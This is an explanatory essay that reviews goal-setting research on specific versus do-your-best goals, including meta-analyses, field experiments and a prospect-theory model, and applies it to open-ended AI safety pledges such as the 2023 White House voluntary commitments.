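# Specific goals versus "do your best": what goal-setting research shows and what it predicts for AI safety pledges without targets

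## Specific goals, do-your-best goals and open-ended AI safety pledges

Goal-setting research, a branch of organizational psychology, studies how goals affect people's performance. Its best-known finding is that people with a specific, difficult goal usually outperform people told only to do their best. Some of the many public safety promises AI companies have made read much like "do your best". An early example dates from July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the US government, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The seventh is a general promise that covers "advancing AI safety research", empowering the companies' trust and safety teams, looking after children and privacy, and proactively managing AI's risks.

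It is hard to say what would count as keeping that promise, because the seventh commitment has no amount, date or test of completion. A company that publishes one safety paper a year is advancing AI safety research, and so is a company with several hundred people working on it. Arguably, so is a company that has just cut its safety team in half, provided the remaining half keeps publishing. The companies said they intended all eight commitments to last until regulation covers substantially the same issues, but that fixes only how long the promise runs. The first commitment also covers safety research and is slightly more specific, mentioning work on how AI systems reach their decisions and on robustness against misuse, but it has no quantity either.

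Other parts of the same document are easier to check. Under the sixth commitment, companies publish a report for every significant new model release within scope, which should include the safety evaluations they conducted and the model's significant limitations. People can disagree about what "significant" means, but an outsider can see whether a report exists.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, ran into this problem when they tried to score the signatories, who by then numbered sixteen. They concluded that the commitments as written lack "decidable criteria", and they broke the text into 30 yes-or-no questions. The seventh commitment yielded four. Does the company empower its trust and safety teams? Does it advance AI safety research? Does it take steps to advance privacy, and to protect children? The remaining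 aim, managing AI's risks, got no question of its own. A company earned each point if its public documents were enough to show that it had done the thing in question, which left the scorers to decide what "advancing" required. (The average across all eight commitments was 53%.)

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show completion, for the sake of accountability, because the public cannot check a promise that nobody can define. Goal-setting researchers claim that vague goals also make people perform worse, which would be a reason to be specific even if nobody outside were checking. That claim is at issue for the seventh commitment and other open-ended pledges, meaning public promises of effort or intent that state no amount, date or test of completion.

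### The vocabulary of goal-setting research

*Goal Setting and Task Performance*, a review of the field by Locke, Shaw and colleagues (1980), defines a goal as what an individual is trying to accomplish, which includes quotas, deadlines and budgets. Experimenters mostly use the word more narrowly, for a standard of proficiency on a task, usually with a time limit. For example, two people given the same sheet of addition problems have the same task but different goals if the experimenter asks one to finish a large number in 30 minutes and the other to finish a small number.

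A goal's specificity is how exactly it states what counts as reaching it, and its difficulty is how far it exceeds what the person usually achieves. The two vary separately. Suppose a crew normally loads its trucks to 60% of the legal weight. "Load to 90%" is specific and difficult, while "load to 40%" is just as specific but takes no effort. "Load far more than you did last week" is difficult but vague, because nobody can say exactly when the crew has done it. Similarly, an AI developer's promise to publish one safety paper by 2030 would be specific, but almost any developer could keep it without changing anything.

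A do-your-best goal is an instruction to try as hard as possible, with no level to reach. Goal-setting experiments usually compare it with a goal that is both specific and difficult. If people with the specific, difficult goal do better, the experiment cannot show whether specificity or difficulty was responsible. Mento, Steel and Karren (1987), in *A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance*, label this comparison "goal specificity/difficulty".

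Researchers have had more success at isolating the effect of difficulty than that of specificity, because they can compare hard numerical goals with easy ones. Locke and colleagues found relatively few studies of specificity alone. Two experiments on learning from written passages favored specific learning instructions over general ones, while surveys of managers and technicians showed no consistent pattern. Locke and colleagues also discuss two studies in which the "goal" was only how strongly people said they intended to perform well. Those studies gave borderline or negative results, which they suspect was because the intentions were vague. When other researchers asked people specifically whether they intended to stay in an organization or leave it, the answers did predict what they later did.

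Locke and colleagues also do not expect a specific goal to beat "do your best" if it is only moderately hard. In one experiment they cite, on a test of perceptual speed, people with hard goals outperformed the do-your-best group, but people with moderate goals did not. In another, on proofreading, the experimenter set the goal at the median score from a pretest. People in every condition exceeded it, and the goal made no difference.

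Goals can also be set for performance or for learning. A performance goal sets a target result, such as selling 50 policies or loading to 90%. A learning goal is to find or master a number of ways of doing the task, whatever the score, such as five ways to balance a load. The difference matters little when people already know how to do the work, but it matters a good deal when they don't, as in safety research on systems that nobody fully understands.

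Moderators are conditions that make an effect larger or smaller, or reverse it. Goal-setting theory has four main ones: task complexity, feedback on progress, whether people have the resources they need, and commitment to the goal. Goal commitment here means a person's determination to reach a goal and not give it up, whereas a "commitment" in AI policy is a promise, which someone can make without much determination to keep it.

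### What an effect size of 0.34 means

Early reviewers of goal-setting research counted studies. Locke and colleagues, for example, found that specific, hard goals wholly or partly outperformed the alternatives in 99 of 110 studies. Such a count shows that the direction of the result is reliable, but not how large the gain is. Mento and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of counting studies, known as the voting method. They instead used meta-analysis, which statistically pools many studies of the same question to estimate the size of the effect.

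Pooling studies requires a common scale, because one study measures tons of timber and another counts anagrams. The usual choice is the effect size d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around the average).

*Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change* (Epton, Currie and Armitage, 2017) pooled 384 effect sizes from 141 papers, with 16,523 participants, and found that goal setting had an effect of d = 0.34 on behavior. It included only randomized studies in which the comparison group got the same treatment without the goal.

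Suppose the comparison group solves 50 arithmetic problems on average, with a standard deviation of 10. An effect of 0.34 means that the group with the goal averages 53.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a goal outperforms about 63% of the people without one, compared with 50% if the goal had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect, 0.28 to 0.41, corresponds to about 61% to 66%.

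The two groups still overlap heavily. If one person is chosen at random from each, the one with the goal will score higher about six times in ten. The effect size, d, measures the difference between the groups relative to the spread of scores. If the comparison group's scores had a standard deviation of only 2 problems, the same 0.34 would amount to less than one extra problem. Whether an improvement is worth having depends on the task.

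Epton and colleagues call their effect small. Earlier meta-analyses, which drew more heavily on workplace tasks, found somewhat larger ones.

### Where the theory came from

The idea that setting a purpose in advance guides what people do goes back at least to the Würzburg school, a group of psychologists working in Germany around 1900. In industry, Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", arrived at the idea separately and gave each worker a specific task for the day. Management by objectives, in which managers and staff agree on targets and review them, descends from that practice and is still used.

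In laboratory experiments published in 1935, the British psychologist C. A. Mace compared people who were simply trying to do their best at arithmetic with people who had a definite score to aim for. The people with a target score improved more. Hardly anyone built on this for decades. Many American psychologists of the period were behaviorists, who wanted to explain action through stimuli and responses and distrusted explanations that appealed to what people had in mind.

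Thomas Ryan, a psychologist at Cornell University, argued instead that conscious purposes are an immediate cause of human action, and that researchers should test this directly. His book came out only in 1970, but by then the idea had a following at Cornell. Edwin Locke, whose curriculum vitae lists a 1964 Cornell dissertation on intentions, ran a long series of experiments on it. *Toward a Theory of Task Motivation and Incentives* (Locke, 1968) drew the results together, starting from the premise that "an individual's conscious ideas regulate his actions". Two of the findings became the core of the theory. Hard goals produce more output than easy ones, and specific hard goals produce more than "do your best". Locke also argued that incentives such as money and feedback work largely through the goals they lead people to adopt.

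Much of this evidence came from short laboratory tasks, so it was unclear whether the findings would hold in real jobs. Gary Latham, who worked as a staff psychologist in industry before joining the University of Toronto, did much to answer that question. In the 1970s, he and various colleagues ran field experiments with logging crews, truck drivers, typists, and a group of engineers and scientists, who were the most similar to the staff of an AI laboratory. Latham then worked with Locke, and their 1990 book, *A Theory of Goal Setting and Task Performance*, set out the full theory, based on nearly 400 studies.

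### From people at tasks to companies making promises

A behaviorist might describe an assigned goal as just another stimulus. Locke and colleagues reply that an assigned goal can hardly regulate the behavior of someone who rejects it, so the goal that regulates behavior must be the person's own. By the same reasoning, a company's pledge affects safety research only if it changes the personal goals of people inside the company, such as the executives who divide up computing power and staff and the researchers who choose projects. Those people may have exact internal targets even when the public pledge is vague, or they may never have read the pledge.

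There is some reason to expect the findings to apply to companies' AI safety pledges. Epton and colleagues found that goals worked particularly well when they were difficult, when people set them publicly, and when they belonged to a group. A company's pledge is public and belongs to a group, though the groups in the experiments were far smaller and had an agreed task.

The experiments also counted both groups' solved problems in the same way, so they could show that the do-your-best group fell short. No comparable count exists for "advancing AI safety research", so a company may do less than it could have without any visible shortfall.

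The biggest difference between the experiments and the pledges is who picks the goal. Experimenters randomly assign people to a specific goal or to "do your best", so they can attribute differences in results to the goal. Companies choose or negotiate their own promises. A firm that means to do little has good reason to prefer loose wording, and Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action while nothing changes. If companies with open-ended pledges turn out to do less, the vagueness may have weakened their effort, as the experiments would suggest, or it may only have reflected how much effort they intended. Locke and colleagues could reasonably assume that people in a laboratory with no assigned goal were probably trying to do their best. It is less safe to assume this of a company that has promised, in general terms, to advance safety research.

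## How much better specific, difficult goals do in experiments

One of the best-known goal-setting studies took place at six logging operations in Oklahoma, where crews cut down trees and trucked them to a mill that weighed each load. The crews had been told to do their best and were filling the trucks to a little over 60% of the legal net weight. Gary Latham and J. James Baldes, who published the study in 1975, gave them a specific, difficult goal of 94%, with no extra pay for reaching it.

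According to *The "Practical Significance" of Locke's Theory of Goal Setting* (Borst, 2021), a student's summary of the paper, Latham and Baldes collected the weights of all 36 trucks for three months before announcing the goal and nine months afterwards. Loads rose above 80% of the legal weight within the first month and above 90% within the next few, and stayed high until the study ended. Going from about 62% to 90% means each trip carried roughly 45% more timber.

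Latham (2001), in *The Reciprocal Transfer of Learning from Journals to Practice*, calls this a time series design, which means that he and Baldes measured the same trucks repeatedly before and after the change. Neither Latham nor Borst mentions a control group of trucks that carried on under the old instruction. Without one, anything else that changed around the same time could have contributed. Borst suggests staff turnover and the type of wood, since logs of similar size can differ in weight. The seasons could also have contributed, because a three-month baseline covers only a quarter of the year. None of these explains very well why loads jumped within a month and then stayed up. It is harder to rule out that the crews were responding to management's new interest in load weights and would have improved without a numerical target.

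Latham had already run a study that handled this better. In 1974, he and a colleague, Kinne, randomly assigned logging crews either a specific, high goal for cutting down trees or an instruction to do their best. Within the first week, the crews with the goal had higher productivity and better attendance. Both groups knew that someone was taking an interest in their work, so attention alone cannot explain the difference.

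Latham's employer, the timber company Weyerhaeuser, then asked how to motivate its engineers and scientists. The four research directors disagreed, and their disagreement shaped the experiment. One thought it would be insulting to ask scientists, most of whom had graduate degrees, to set goals, so Latham added "do your best" as an option. Nine groups each received one of three kinds of goal (assigned, jointly set or "do your best") and one of three rewards (praise, public recognition or money). A tenth group, in Oklahoma, served as a comparison. Without specific goals, none of the rewards raised performance above the comparison group's. Scientists who helped set their goals chose higher ones than management assigned, and higher goals were associated with better performance.

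In this experiment, though, Latham and his colleagues measured performance by scoring the scientists on behaviors that a job analysis had identified as marks of excellence. The result is therefore about how the scientists worked, and is less informative about whether they made more discoveries.

### Pooling the experiments

The logging trucks were an unusually favorable case. In 1980 Locke and colleagues reviewed field experiments with objective measures of output and found that goal setting alone raised productivity by a median of 16% over untreated control groups. When employers combined goals with incentives, the median gain was 46%.

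Other early summaries were less careful about what they compared. Locke and colleagues reported that all 24 field experiments on specific, challenging goals had favorable results. But they counted an experiment as favorable if people with specific goals either beat a do-your-best group or surpassed their own earlier performance. The second criterion would include any study designed like the one on the logging trucks.

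In a 2002 summary of the theory, Locke and Latham put the effect of specific, difficult goals at between d = 0.42 and d = 0.80. The two ends of this range seem to come from different kinds of calculation. The low end matches the meta-analysis by Mento and colleagues before they corrected it for measurement error. The high end matches Hunter and Schmidt's conversion of the 16% median gain into an effect size, which amounts to assuming that the standard deviation of workers' output is 20% of the average (16% / 20% = 0.80). If output varies more than that between workers, the same 16% gain is a smaller effect.

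Mento and colleagues pooled 49 studies with 5,844 participants, comparing specific, hard goals with general goals, do-your-best instructions or no goal. They estimated d = 0.44, up from 0.42 before correcting for unreliable measurement. Noise in a performance measure widens the spread of scores, which makes d look smaller than it is. By the rule of thumb that Hunter and Schmidt used, 0.44 corresponds to about 9% more output, far less than the 45% increase in timber per truck.

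This figure is separate from Mento and colleagues' estimate for difficulty alone, which was 0.58 across 70 studies comparing hard goals with easy ones.

The overall 0.44 combines 26 laboratory studies, which averaged 0.57, with 23 field studies, which averaged 0.35. Mento and colleagues tested five possible reasons for the variation between studies, including setting, feedback and education, and only setting was statistically significant in their regression analysis. A plausible explanation is that people in a laboratory have nothing else to do for half an hour, while people at work have other duties and their results also depend on colleagues and equipment.

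The effect is larger for groups. In *The effect of goal setting on group performance*, Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends (2011) found that groups with specific, difficult goals outperformed groups with nonspecific goals by d = 0.80 ± 0.35. That estimate rests on only 23 effect sizes, and they note a striking lack of recent field studies in organizations. Groups with easy or moderately difficult goals also outperformed those with nonspecific goals, but by less. The average across all 49 effect sizes for group goals was 0.56.

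Kleingeld and colleagues also studied individual goals in groups whose members depend on each other's work. Groups did far worse when each person aimed to maximize their own performance (d = -1.75, from six effect sizes), and far better when each aimed to maximize their contribution to the group's result (d = 1.20, from four). Ten effect sizes are thin evidence, but the result is relevant to any organization that splits a shared target into personal ones.

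### Why the randomized trials give a smaller number

*Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change* reports a lower estimate than all of these, 0.34. Epton, Currie and Armitage attribute the difference mainly to stricter methods. They left out correlational studies, included unpublished dissertations, and included studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the data, entering the effects of those studies as zero.

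The first of these reasons does not explain the difference from Mento and colleagues' estimate. Their eight correlational studies had a smaller average effect (0.33) than their 41 experiments (0.49), so dropping the correlational studies would have raised their estimate. The dissertations cannot explain much either, because they made up 13 of the 141 papers and whether a study was peer-reviewed made no detectable difference to its result.

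Epton and colleagues entered 52 of their 384 effect sizes as zero, and without those zeros the average is 0.40. Entering zero for a non-significant result is cautious, since a small study can miss a modest real effect.

A simpler reason for much of the remaining gap is that the 0.34 covers goals of every difficulty. The figure for difficult goals alone is 0.45, almost exactly what Mento and colleagues found thirty years earlier. The two sets of studies probably overlap, though, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

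| Pooled by | Comparison | Effect sizes | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mento and colleagues | Specific, hard goal against general goal, do-your-best or no goal | 49 | 0.44 |
| Kleingeld and colleagues | Specific, difficult group goal against nonspecific group goal | 23 | 0.80 |
| Epton and colleagues | Goal of any difficulty against the same treatment without a goal | 384 | 0.34 |
| Epton and colleagues | Difficult goal against the same treatment without a goal | 127 | 0.45 |

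In about two thirds of the comparisons in the randomized trials (253 of 384), the experimenters told the control group to do its best. In most of the others, the control group had its performance measured without any goal, or got some other treatment. The advantage of having a goal was about the same whether or not the control group was told to do its best. This suggests that telling people to do their best does little more than telling them nothing, although it compares different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

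### Missing studies, students and short follow-ups

A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, because its results are noisy. If researchers and journals mostly publish significant results, published small studies tend to show bigger effects than large ones. Epton and colleagues used the Egger test to check their 384 effect sizes for this pattern and found a significant skew (p = 0.013), so the literature is probably missing some small studies in which goals did little or nothing.

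To check whether the skew had inflated the average, they then kept only the 69 of 384 comparisons that had at least 35 people in each group. The average effect in these was 0.38, with a confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.50. This was no smaller than the overall average, which suggests that small studies with large chance effects had not inflated it.

That is reassuring, but 35 people per group is not many. Epton and colleagues chose the number because it gives a study a 55% chance of detecting an effect of 0.50. It gives only about a 29% chance of detecting an effect of 0.34, the review's own estimate. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which would take nearly 140 people per group for an effect that size. Even the better-powered studies were therefore too small to detect it reliably, and publication bias could have affected them too.

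Epton and colleagues also calculated a "fail-safe" number of 269, which they describe as how many unpublished studies with no effect it would take to make their finding non-significant. But 269 appears to be the number needed to reduce the average effect to 0.20, the conventional mark for a small effect, because adding 269 zeros to 384 effects that average 0.34 gives an average of 0.20. The finding is fairly robust, since a small effect would remain even with that many missing studies, although 269 is fewer than the number of effect sizes already in the pool.

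The quality of the individual trials was mediocre. In 98% of cases, researchers reported randomizing participants without describing how, and the experimenter knew who was in which group. An experimenter who hopes the goal will work can encourage the group given that goal a little more, perhaps without noticing. Study quality made no difference to the size of the effect, but 98% of cases were in the same quality category, so there was hardly any variation to analyze.

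Two thirds of the cases used university students, and almost half involved mental tasks such as completing a maze in a certain number of moves. Only 7% involved production, which included building Lego models. On average, the researchers measured results 2.1 weeks after setting the goal. The length of this interval made no difference, but few of the studies can have run for long, and an AI company's pledge is supposed to hold for years.

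The reliance on students may have made the effect look smaller. Epton and colleagues found weaker effects among students and in universities, and stronger ones in workplaces, though only 30 cases came from workplaces. But Mento and colleagues had earlier found larger effects in the laboratory than in the field. It is unclear which is right, so 0.34 could be too low or too high for a paid professional.

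### Sport, and control groups that set their own goals

The recent result that least fits the case for specific goals comes from sport. *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport* (2022) pooled 27 studies with 1,764 participants and found that goals of all kinds improved performance by d = 0.47. The effect was 0.37 for specific goals and 0.72 for non-specific goals, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that non-specific goals appear to be just as effective as specific ones.

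This result may not contradict goal-setting theory, because its categories differ from those in the older experiments. The researchers counted "process goals" as non-specific. A process goal concerns what an athlete focuses on while performing a skill, such as the movement of the arm in throwing a dart. These goals had by far the largest effect (1.36). They set no target score, but unlike "do your best", they give the athlete a good deal of guidance on what to do. The specific group included outcome goals, such as winning, which had almost no effect (0.09).

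The researchers raise further cautions. Too few studies gave enough information to code how difficult the goals were, so easy specific goals may have diluted the average. More than half the participants were novices, who may do better with learning goals than with a target score. Two dart-throwing studies, both by Zimmerman and Kitsantas, reported very large effects of about 2.4 among the women they tested. The review covered only published work, and 20 of the 27 studies were not randomized trials.

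The 2022 meta-analysis also left out 27 studies, as many as it kept, because they measured performance but no psychological outcome and it required both. Kyllo and Landers's 1995 meta-analysis of sport and exercise found an overall goal-setting effect of 0.34, and the 2022 researchers read its findings on specificity as agreeing with theirs.

In nearly a third of the studies in the sport review, the comparison condition was an instruction such as "do your best", and goals beat it by about as much as they beat having no goal. So the review is weak evidence that "do your best" works as well as a target. It is better evidence that some goals without a number can work very well if they tell people where to direct their attention.

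Sport researchers have also found that people in control groups set their own goals, a problem that affects the whole field. In one 1985 study, 83% of the participants in a control condition did so, and they performed about as well as the people who were assigned goals. Locke has warned that this will often happen unless experimenters take precautions, such as withholding feedback on scores. None of the non-randomized studies in the sport review checked for it.

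When control participants set their own goals, the experiment understates how much difference having a goal makes. A null result may only mean that both groups had goals. Similarly, people inside a company with an open-ended safety pledge may have exact targets of their own. If they do, the pledge's vagueness would probably do less harm than a comparison with people who have no goals would suggest.

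### The separate dispute over unconscious goals

Some of the sharpest criticism of "goal" research in recent years is about goal priming, in which researchers test whether a subtle cue can make people work harder without anyone setting them a goal. In one field experiment, employees at a fund-raising call center who saw a photograph of a woman winning a race raised nearly 30% more money than colleagues who had not seen it. Latham, who has been a leading researcher on priming too, pooled eight field studies of it with three colleagues in 2021 and found an average effect of 0.68.

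Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, pointed out that this is twice the 0.34 that Epton and colleagues found for explicit goals. It would be odd if a photograph that people barely notice worked better than telling them what to aim for. Shanks and Vadillo reassembled the field studies, 13 in all, and got a raw average effect of 0.64. The smaller studies had much larger effects, and the typical group had only about 30 people.

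They then tried several statistical corrections for unpublished results and considered two reliable enough for this kind of data. One estimates what a study of unlimited size would find. It gave a negative estimate, which they attributed to sampling error. The other estimates how likely non-significant studies are to be published and adjusts for it, which gave 0.30, with a confidence interval from -0.11 to 0.70. Neither result supports a reliable effect in the workplace.

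*Gary Latham*, a critique posted on Replication Index in 2026, continued the argument by sorting 69 effect sizes from a later meta-analysis by Latham's group according to who ran the studies. Studies by Latham and his collaborators produced significant results 78% of the time, compared with 24% for studies from other laboratories. When asked about unpublished failures, Latham said there were none: "All my priming studies worked probably because I do pilot studies".

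Doubts about priming do not automatically apply to explicit goals, even though Latham helped build both bodies of research. There are a few dozen priming studies, and the successful ones come mostly from one circle of researchers. Mace found an advantage for explicit target scores in 1935, decades before Latham's first paper, and the randomized trials that Epton and colleagues pooled cover health, education, sport and production.

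Shanks and Vadillo's paper describes one finding that does bear on explicit goals. Kvarven and colleagues collected psychology meta-analyses of effects that had also been tested in a preregistered experiment, one whose methods and analysis the researchers had fixed publicly in advance. Every one of the meta-analyses had overestimated the effect. Epton and colleagues stopped searching for studies in November 2015, before preregistration was common, so there is no obvious reason why their meta-analysis should be an exception. They also entered 52 results as zero, which lowers their average and may offset some of the inflation. On balance, their averages of 0.34 for goals in general and 0.45 for difficult goals are probably somewhat too high.

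## Why people told to do their best do less than they could

It is surprising that specific, difficult goals have any advantage, even if the true advantage is somewhat smaller than the published averages. An experimenter who tells people to do their best seems to have already asked for as much as they can give, whereas people aiming at a number can stop when they reach it.

Locke and Latham argue that people who try to do their best mostly don't manage it, because they have only their own judgment to tell them whether a result is good enough. Suppose a student solves 42 addition problems in half an hour. The room was stuffy and the sums were dull, so the student concludes that 42 was about as many as anyone could expect, and would have concluded the same about 38. If the goal had been 50, 42 would have fallen short however stuffy the room was. In *Disentangling the Effects of Goal Difficulty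 and Specificity*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University, Kuljanin (2008) quotes Locke and Latham as writing that people with vague goals "give themselves the benefit of the doubt" when they judge their own performance.

People can do less than they could without being lazy or dishonest. Someone can work steadily, get tired and sincerely believe they have nothing left. They can also lower their standard without noticing. Locke and his co-authors argued in 1989 that a specific goal makes it harder to lower the standard, because a lapse that seems acceptable under "do your best" clearly misses a numerical target. Wright and Kacmar found some support for this in 1994. People with specific goals were more committed to them, and changed them less, than people with non-specific goals.

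If people ease off once they are satisfied, how much they do depends on what satisfies them, and that seems to depend on their goal. In *Relationship of Goal Level to Valence and Instrumentality* (1992), Mento, Locke and Klein asked business students how satisfied they would be with various grades. Averaged over the possible grades, students aiming for an A expected the least satisfaction and students aiming for a C expected the most. A student aiming for a C would be happier with a B than one aiming for an A. The students also expected an A average to bring them more pride and better careers, so they had good reasons to aim high even though it would make them harder to please. Locke and Latham conclude that people with high goals produce more because they are not satisfied with less.

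But the students had picked their own goals, and those aiming for an A were probably already stronger students. The survey therefore shows that high goals and high thresholds for satisfaction are correlated, but not that assigning someone a higher goal raises their threshold.

### Specificity narrows the spread, difficulty raises the level

If "do your best" can mean many things, people given that instruction should have widely scattered scores, and giving everyone the same exact target should bring their scores closer together. The average won't necessarily rise, because a group with an exact but easy target would cluster around a low score. Locke therefore expects specificity alone to affect how much performance varies, and difficulty to affect how high it is.

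Locke, Chah and colleagues (1989) tested this in *Separating the Effects of Goal Specificity from Goal Level*, using two experiments that each combined three levels of specificity with three levels of difficulty. In one, participants pressed a key when they saw a red light. People with vague goals went first, and each of them tried to respond as fast as possible, moderately fast and slowly, in varying order. The researchers used these reaction times to set the goals for everyone else. People with moderately specific goals had to respond within a set range of times for each speed, while people with highly specific goals had a single time to hit. For the slow and moderate speeds, that time was the middle of the range. For the fast speed, it was the 90th percentile of what the vague group had managed when going as fast as possible.

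More specific goals reduced the variation between people, as the researchers had expected, and the difficulty of the goal affected how fast they responded. The advantage of the specific, difficult goal over "as fast as possible" was only marginally significant.

Kuljanin objects that reaction time is a poor test of difficulty. The researchers treated faster responses as harder, but pressing a key exactly half a second after a light may be harder than pressing it after 0.3 seconds, because people have to judge the wait. Reaction times did vary more at the slower speeds, and so did each person's own responses. More specific goals did not reduce the variation in each person's own responses. Some of the scatter may therefore have come from trouble with timing, not from people interpreting a vague goal in different ways.

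The other experiment avoided this problem. Participants listed possible improvements to their university's business program, and each person had only one goal. The researchers set the specific, difficult goal at the average number that people had listed when asked for "a large number". People given the exact number did no better than those asked for "a large number", who listed slightly more, though the difference was not significant.

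This experiment is more informative about "do your best". An exact number did not help when it only matched what people already produced when asked vaguely for a lot. Most experimenters choose a much higher number, following Locke's advice to set a difficult goal that no more than 10% of people can reach. The usual experiment therefore compares people aiming for a score that at least nine in ten will miss with people who choose their own, probably lower, standard.

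Kuljanin thinks Locke gives specificity too little credit. In the listing experiment, replacing a low exact number with a high one had a larger effect than replacing "a small number" with "a large number". So specificity may not raise performance by itself, but it seems to make a difficult goal more effective.

### Lenient or just uninformed?

Kuljanin also suggests that people told to do their best may not know what a good score is, rather than being lenient with themselves. In most goal-setting experiments, people given a target learned their scores and could compare the two. The do-your-best group either learned nothing or got scores from work periods of different lengths, which are hard to compare. Locke recommends this precaution to keep control participants from setting their own goals, but it also leaves them unable to work out what their best is.

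People given a target that one person in ten can reach may also take it as a hint about what others have achieved. Meyer and Gellatly found in 1988 that assigned goals changed students' beliefs about how well the average student did on a task. In both of their studies, the students' personal goals correlated more closely with these beliefs (0.73 and 0.71) than with the assigned goals (0.59 and 0.29).

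If Kuljanin is right that people only lack information, showing them how others perform should help even without a target. The evidence is thin. Locke, Chah and colleagues reported that giving feedback to people with vague goals did not change their results, which counts against this explanation. Kuljanin then ran an experiment that varied goal difficulty, goal specificity and whether people saw how others had scored. The results did not match the predictions of goal-setting theory, and Kuljanin concluded that there was still much to learn about how the features of a goal affect performance.

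### Four ways a goal changes what people do

Locke and Latham describe four ways a goal affects performance: it directs attention, raises effort, prolongs effort and prompts people to look for better strategies.

Of the ways a goal affects performance, directing effort depends most on the goal being specific. In a 1969 experiment by Locke and Bryan, drivers received feedback on several aspects of their driving but improved only on those for which they had goals. People may also neglect work that a specific goal leaves out. "Do your best" gives no such direction, so someone writing a report might put the extra effort into the prose, charts or footnotes when the reader may have wanted something else.

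People tend to adjust their effort and pace to the difficulty of their goal. Bryan and Locke showed this in 1967 by giving some people more time than they needed for a set of arithmetic problems. Those people worked more slowly than people with just enough time, because the loose limit had led them to aim lower.

Persistence is effort over time, and we can observe it by letting people choose when to stop. LaPorte and Nath let students read a passage for as long as they liked before a test on it. Students with a hard target for the test read longer. Someone without a target has to decide when they know the passage well enough, and most people can find an acceptable point to stop fairly early.

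Finally, a goal can lead people to look for a better method when working harder is not enough. The drivers in the Oklahoma logging study, for example, modified their trucks so they could estimate a load's weight before driving to the scales. This is the least dependable of the four routes, because it only helps if people can find a better method. The drivers already knew their trucks and their timber, and needed only a way to judge weight.

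### Falling short as a loss

These four routes describe what a goal does, but not why people would mind missing a number that someone else picked. In *Goals as Reference Points*, Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999) drew an explanation from prospect theory, the 1979 account of decision-making by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is often their current situation. Heath, Larrick and Wu argued that a goal can become the reference point, and that loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity then apply to it. Loss aversion means that a loss hurts more than a gain of the same size pleases, and diminishing sensitivity means that each further step away from the reference point matters less than the one before.

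Collins repeats one of their scenarios in *Reference dependence*, a chapter of online notes on behavioral economics. Sally and Trish both usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally sets a goal of 31 and Trish a goal of 39, and both stop, very tired, at 35. Sally, four sit-ups above her goal, is pleased, and Trish, four below hers, is disappointed. If people are loss averse, Trish should be more disappointed than Sally is pleased.

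A small calculation shows how this can affect output as well as feelings. Suppose the effort of producing x units of work counts as a loss of x²/20. Each unit then takes more effort than the last, and at an output of x, one more unit adds about x/10 to the loss. With a goal, the person also gains 1 for every unit above it and loses 2 for every unit below it. Without a goal, the person gains 1 for every unit.

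With no goal, the person keeps working until the effort of another unit reaches 1, which happens at 10 units. A goal of 5 doesn't change this, because each unit beyond 5 is again worth 1.

With a goal of 15, the person continues past 10, because each unit below 15 avoids a loss of 2 and takes effort worth at most 1.5. At 15, another unit is worth only 1, which is less than the effort it takes, so the person stops there. With a goal of 30, the person stops at 20, 10 short of the goal, because the effort for another unit would equal the loss it would avoid.

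| Goal | Output | Gain or loss against the goal | Cost of effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | +10 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 11.25 | -11.25 |
| 30 | 20 | -20 | 20 | -40 |

Any goal up to 10 leaves output at 10, any goal from 10 to 20 produces output equal to the goal, and any goal above 20 produces 20. This fits what Locke and Latham say about "do your best". Someone who privately settles on a comfortable standard of 8 will do no more than someone with no standard, although the same person would produce 20 with a goal of 20 or more. The totals also fit the survey of business students, because higher goals leave the person less satisfied even as output rises.

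The example implies that many people should finish exactly at their goals, and marathon runners do something similar. Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2017), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, examined almost 9.8 million finishing times and found that they bunch at round numbers such as four hours. They attribute this to planning and to changes in effort near the finish line. Although Wu also worked on this study, it is a useful check on the 1999 scenarios because it records what people did, not how they imagined they or someone else would feel. No experimenter gave the runners a number, and they seem to have cared about missing four hours simply because it is a round figure.

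### When the goal is far away

The example uses straight lines, so it leaves out diminishing sensitivity. To include it, suppose the penalty for falling short by d units is 4√d instead of 2d. Both penalties equal 8 at four units short, but the new one changes quickly near the goal and slowly far from it. (This flattening also makes gambles more attractive to someone below the goal.) A person who plans ahead will still produce 15 with a goal of 15. With a goal of 30, the same person stops after about 4 units, fewer than with no goal, because another unit that far from the goal hardly reduces the penalty.

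The exact figure depends on the curve, and I don't expect output to collapse like this in a typical half-hour experiment, where some participants can reach even the hard goal. A distant goal may therefore need nearer ones on the way to it. If the person aims for 15 first, the next unit is worth producing.

This part of the 1999 paper has the clearest support from replication. In 2024, Au and Feldman replicated and extended the original studies in *Revisiting "Goals as Reference Points"*. They found strong support for the claim that people are more willing to exert effort on a near goal than on a distant one. People were also more likely to reach the overall goal when the subgoals were closer. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online catalog, lists the replication as successful.

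### How general is loss aversion?

Both findings that Au and Feldman emphasize concern distance from the goal. The worked example assumes loss aversion, meaning that a unit below the goal matters twice as much as a unit above it, and the evidence for that is more mixed. Marathon runners do seem to feel missing a time goal more strongly than beating it by the same margin, but part of the drop in their satisfaction happens abruptly at the goal, which is not quite what prospect theory predicts.

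Mellers and colleagues (2021) found that pain exceeded pleasure when people felt positively about the reference point, and pleasure exceeded pain when they felt negatively about it. The reference points included exercise goals of 7 or 27 sit-ups and grades of B or D (Mellers and Yin, 2023, *Reference Point Theory*). It seems reasonable that a C would upset someone hoping for a B but would mostly be a pleasant surprise to someone resigned to a D.

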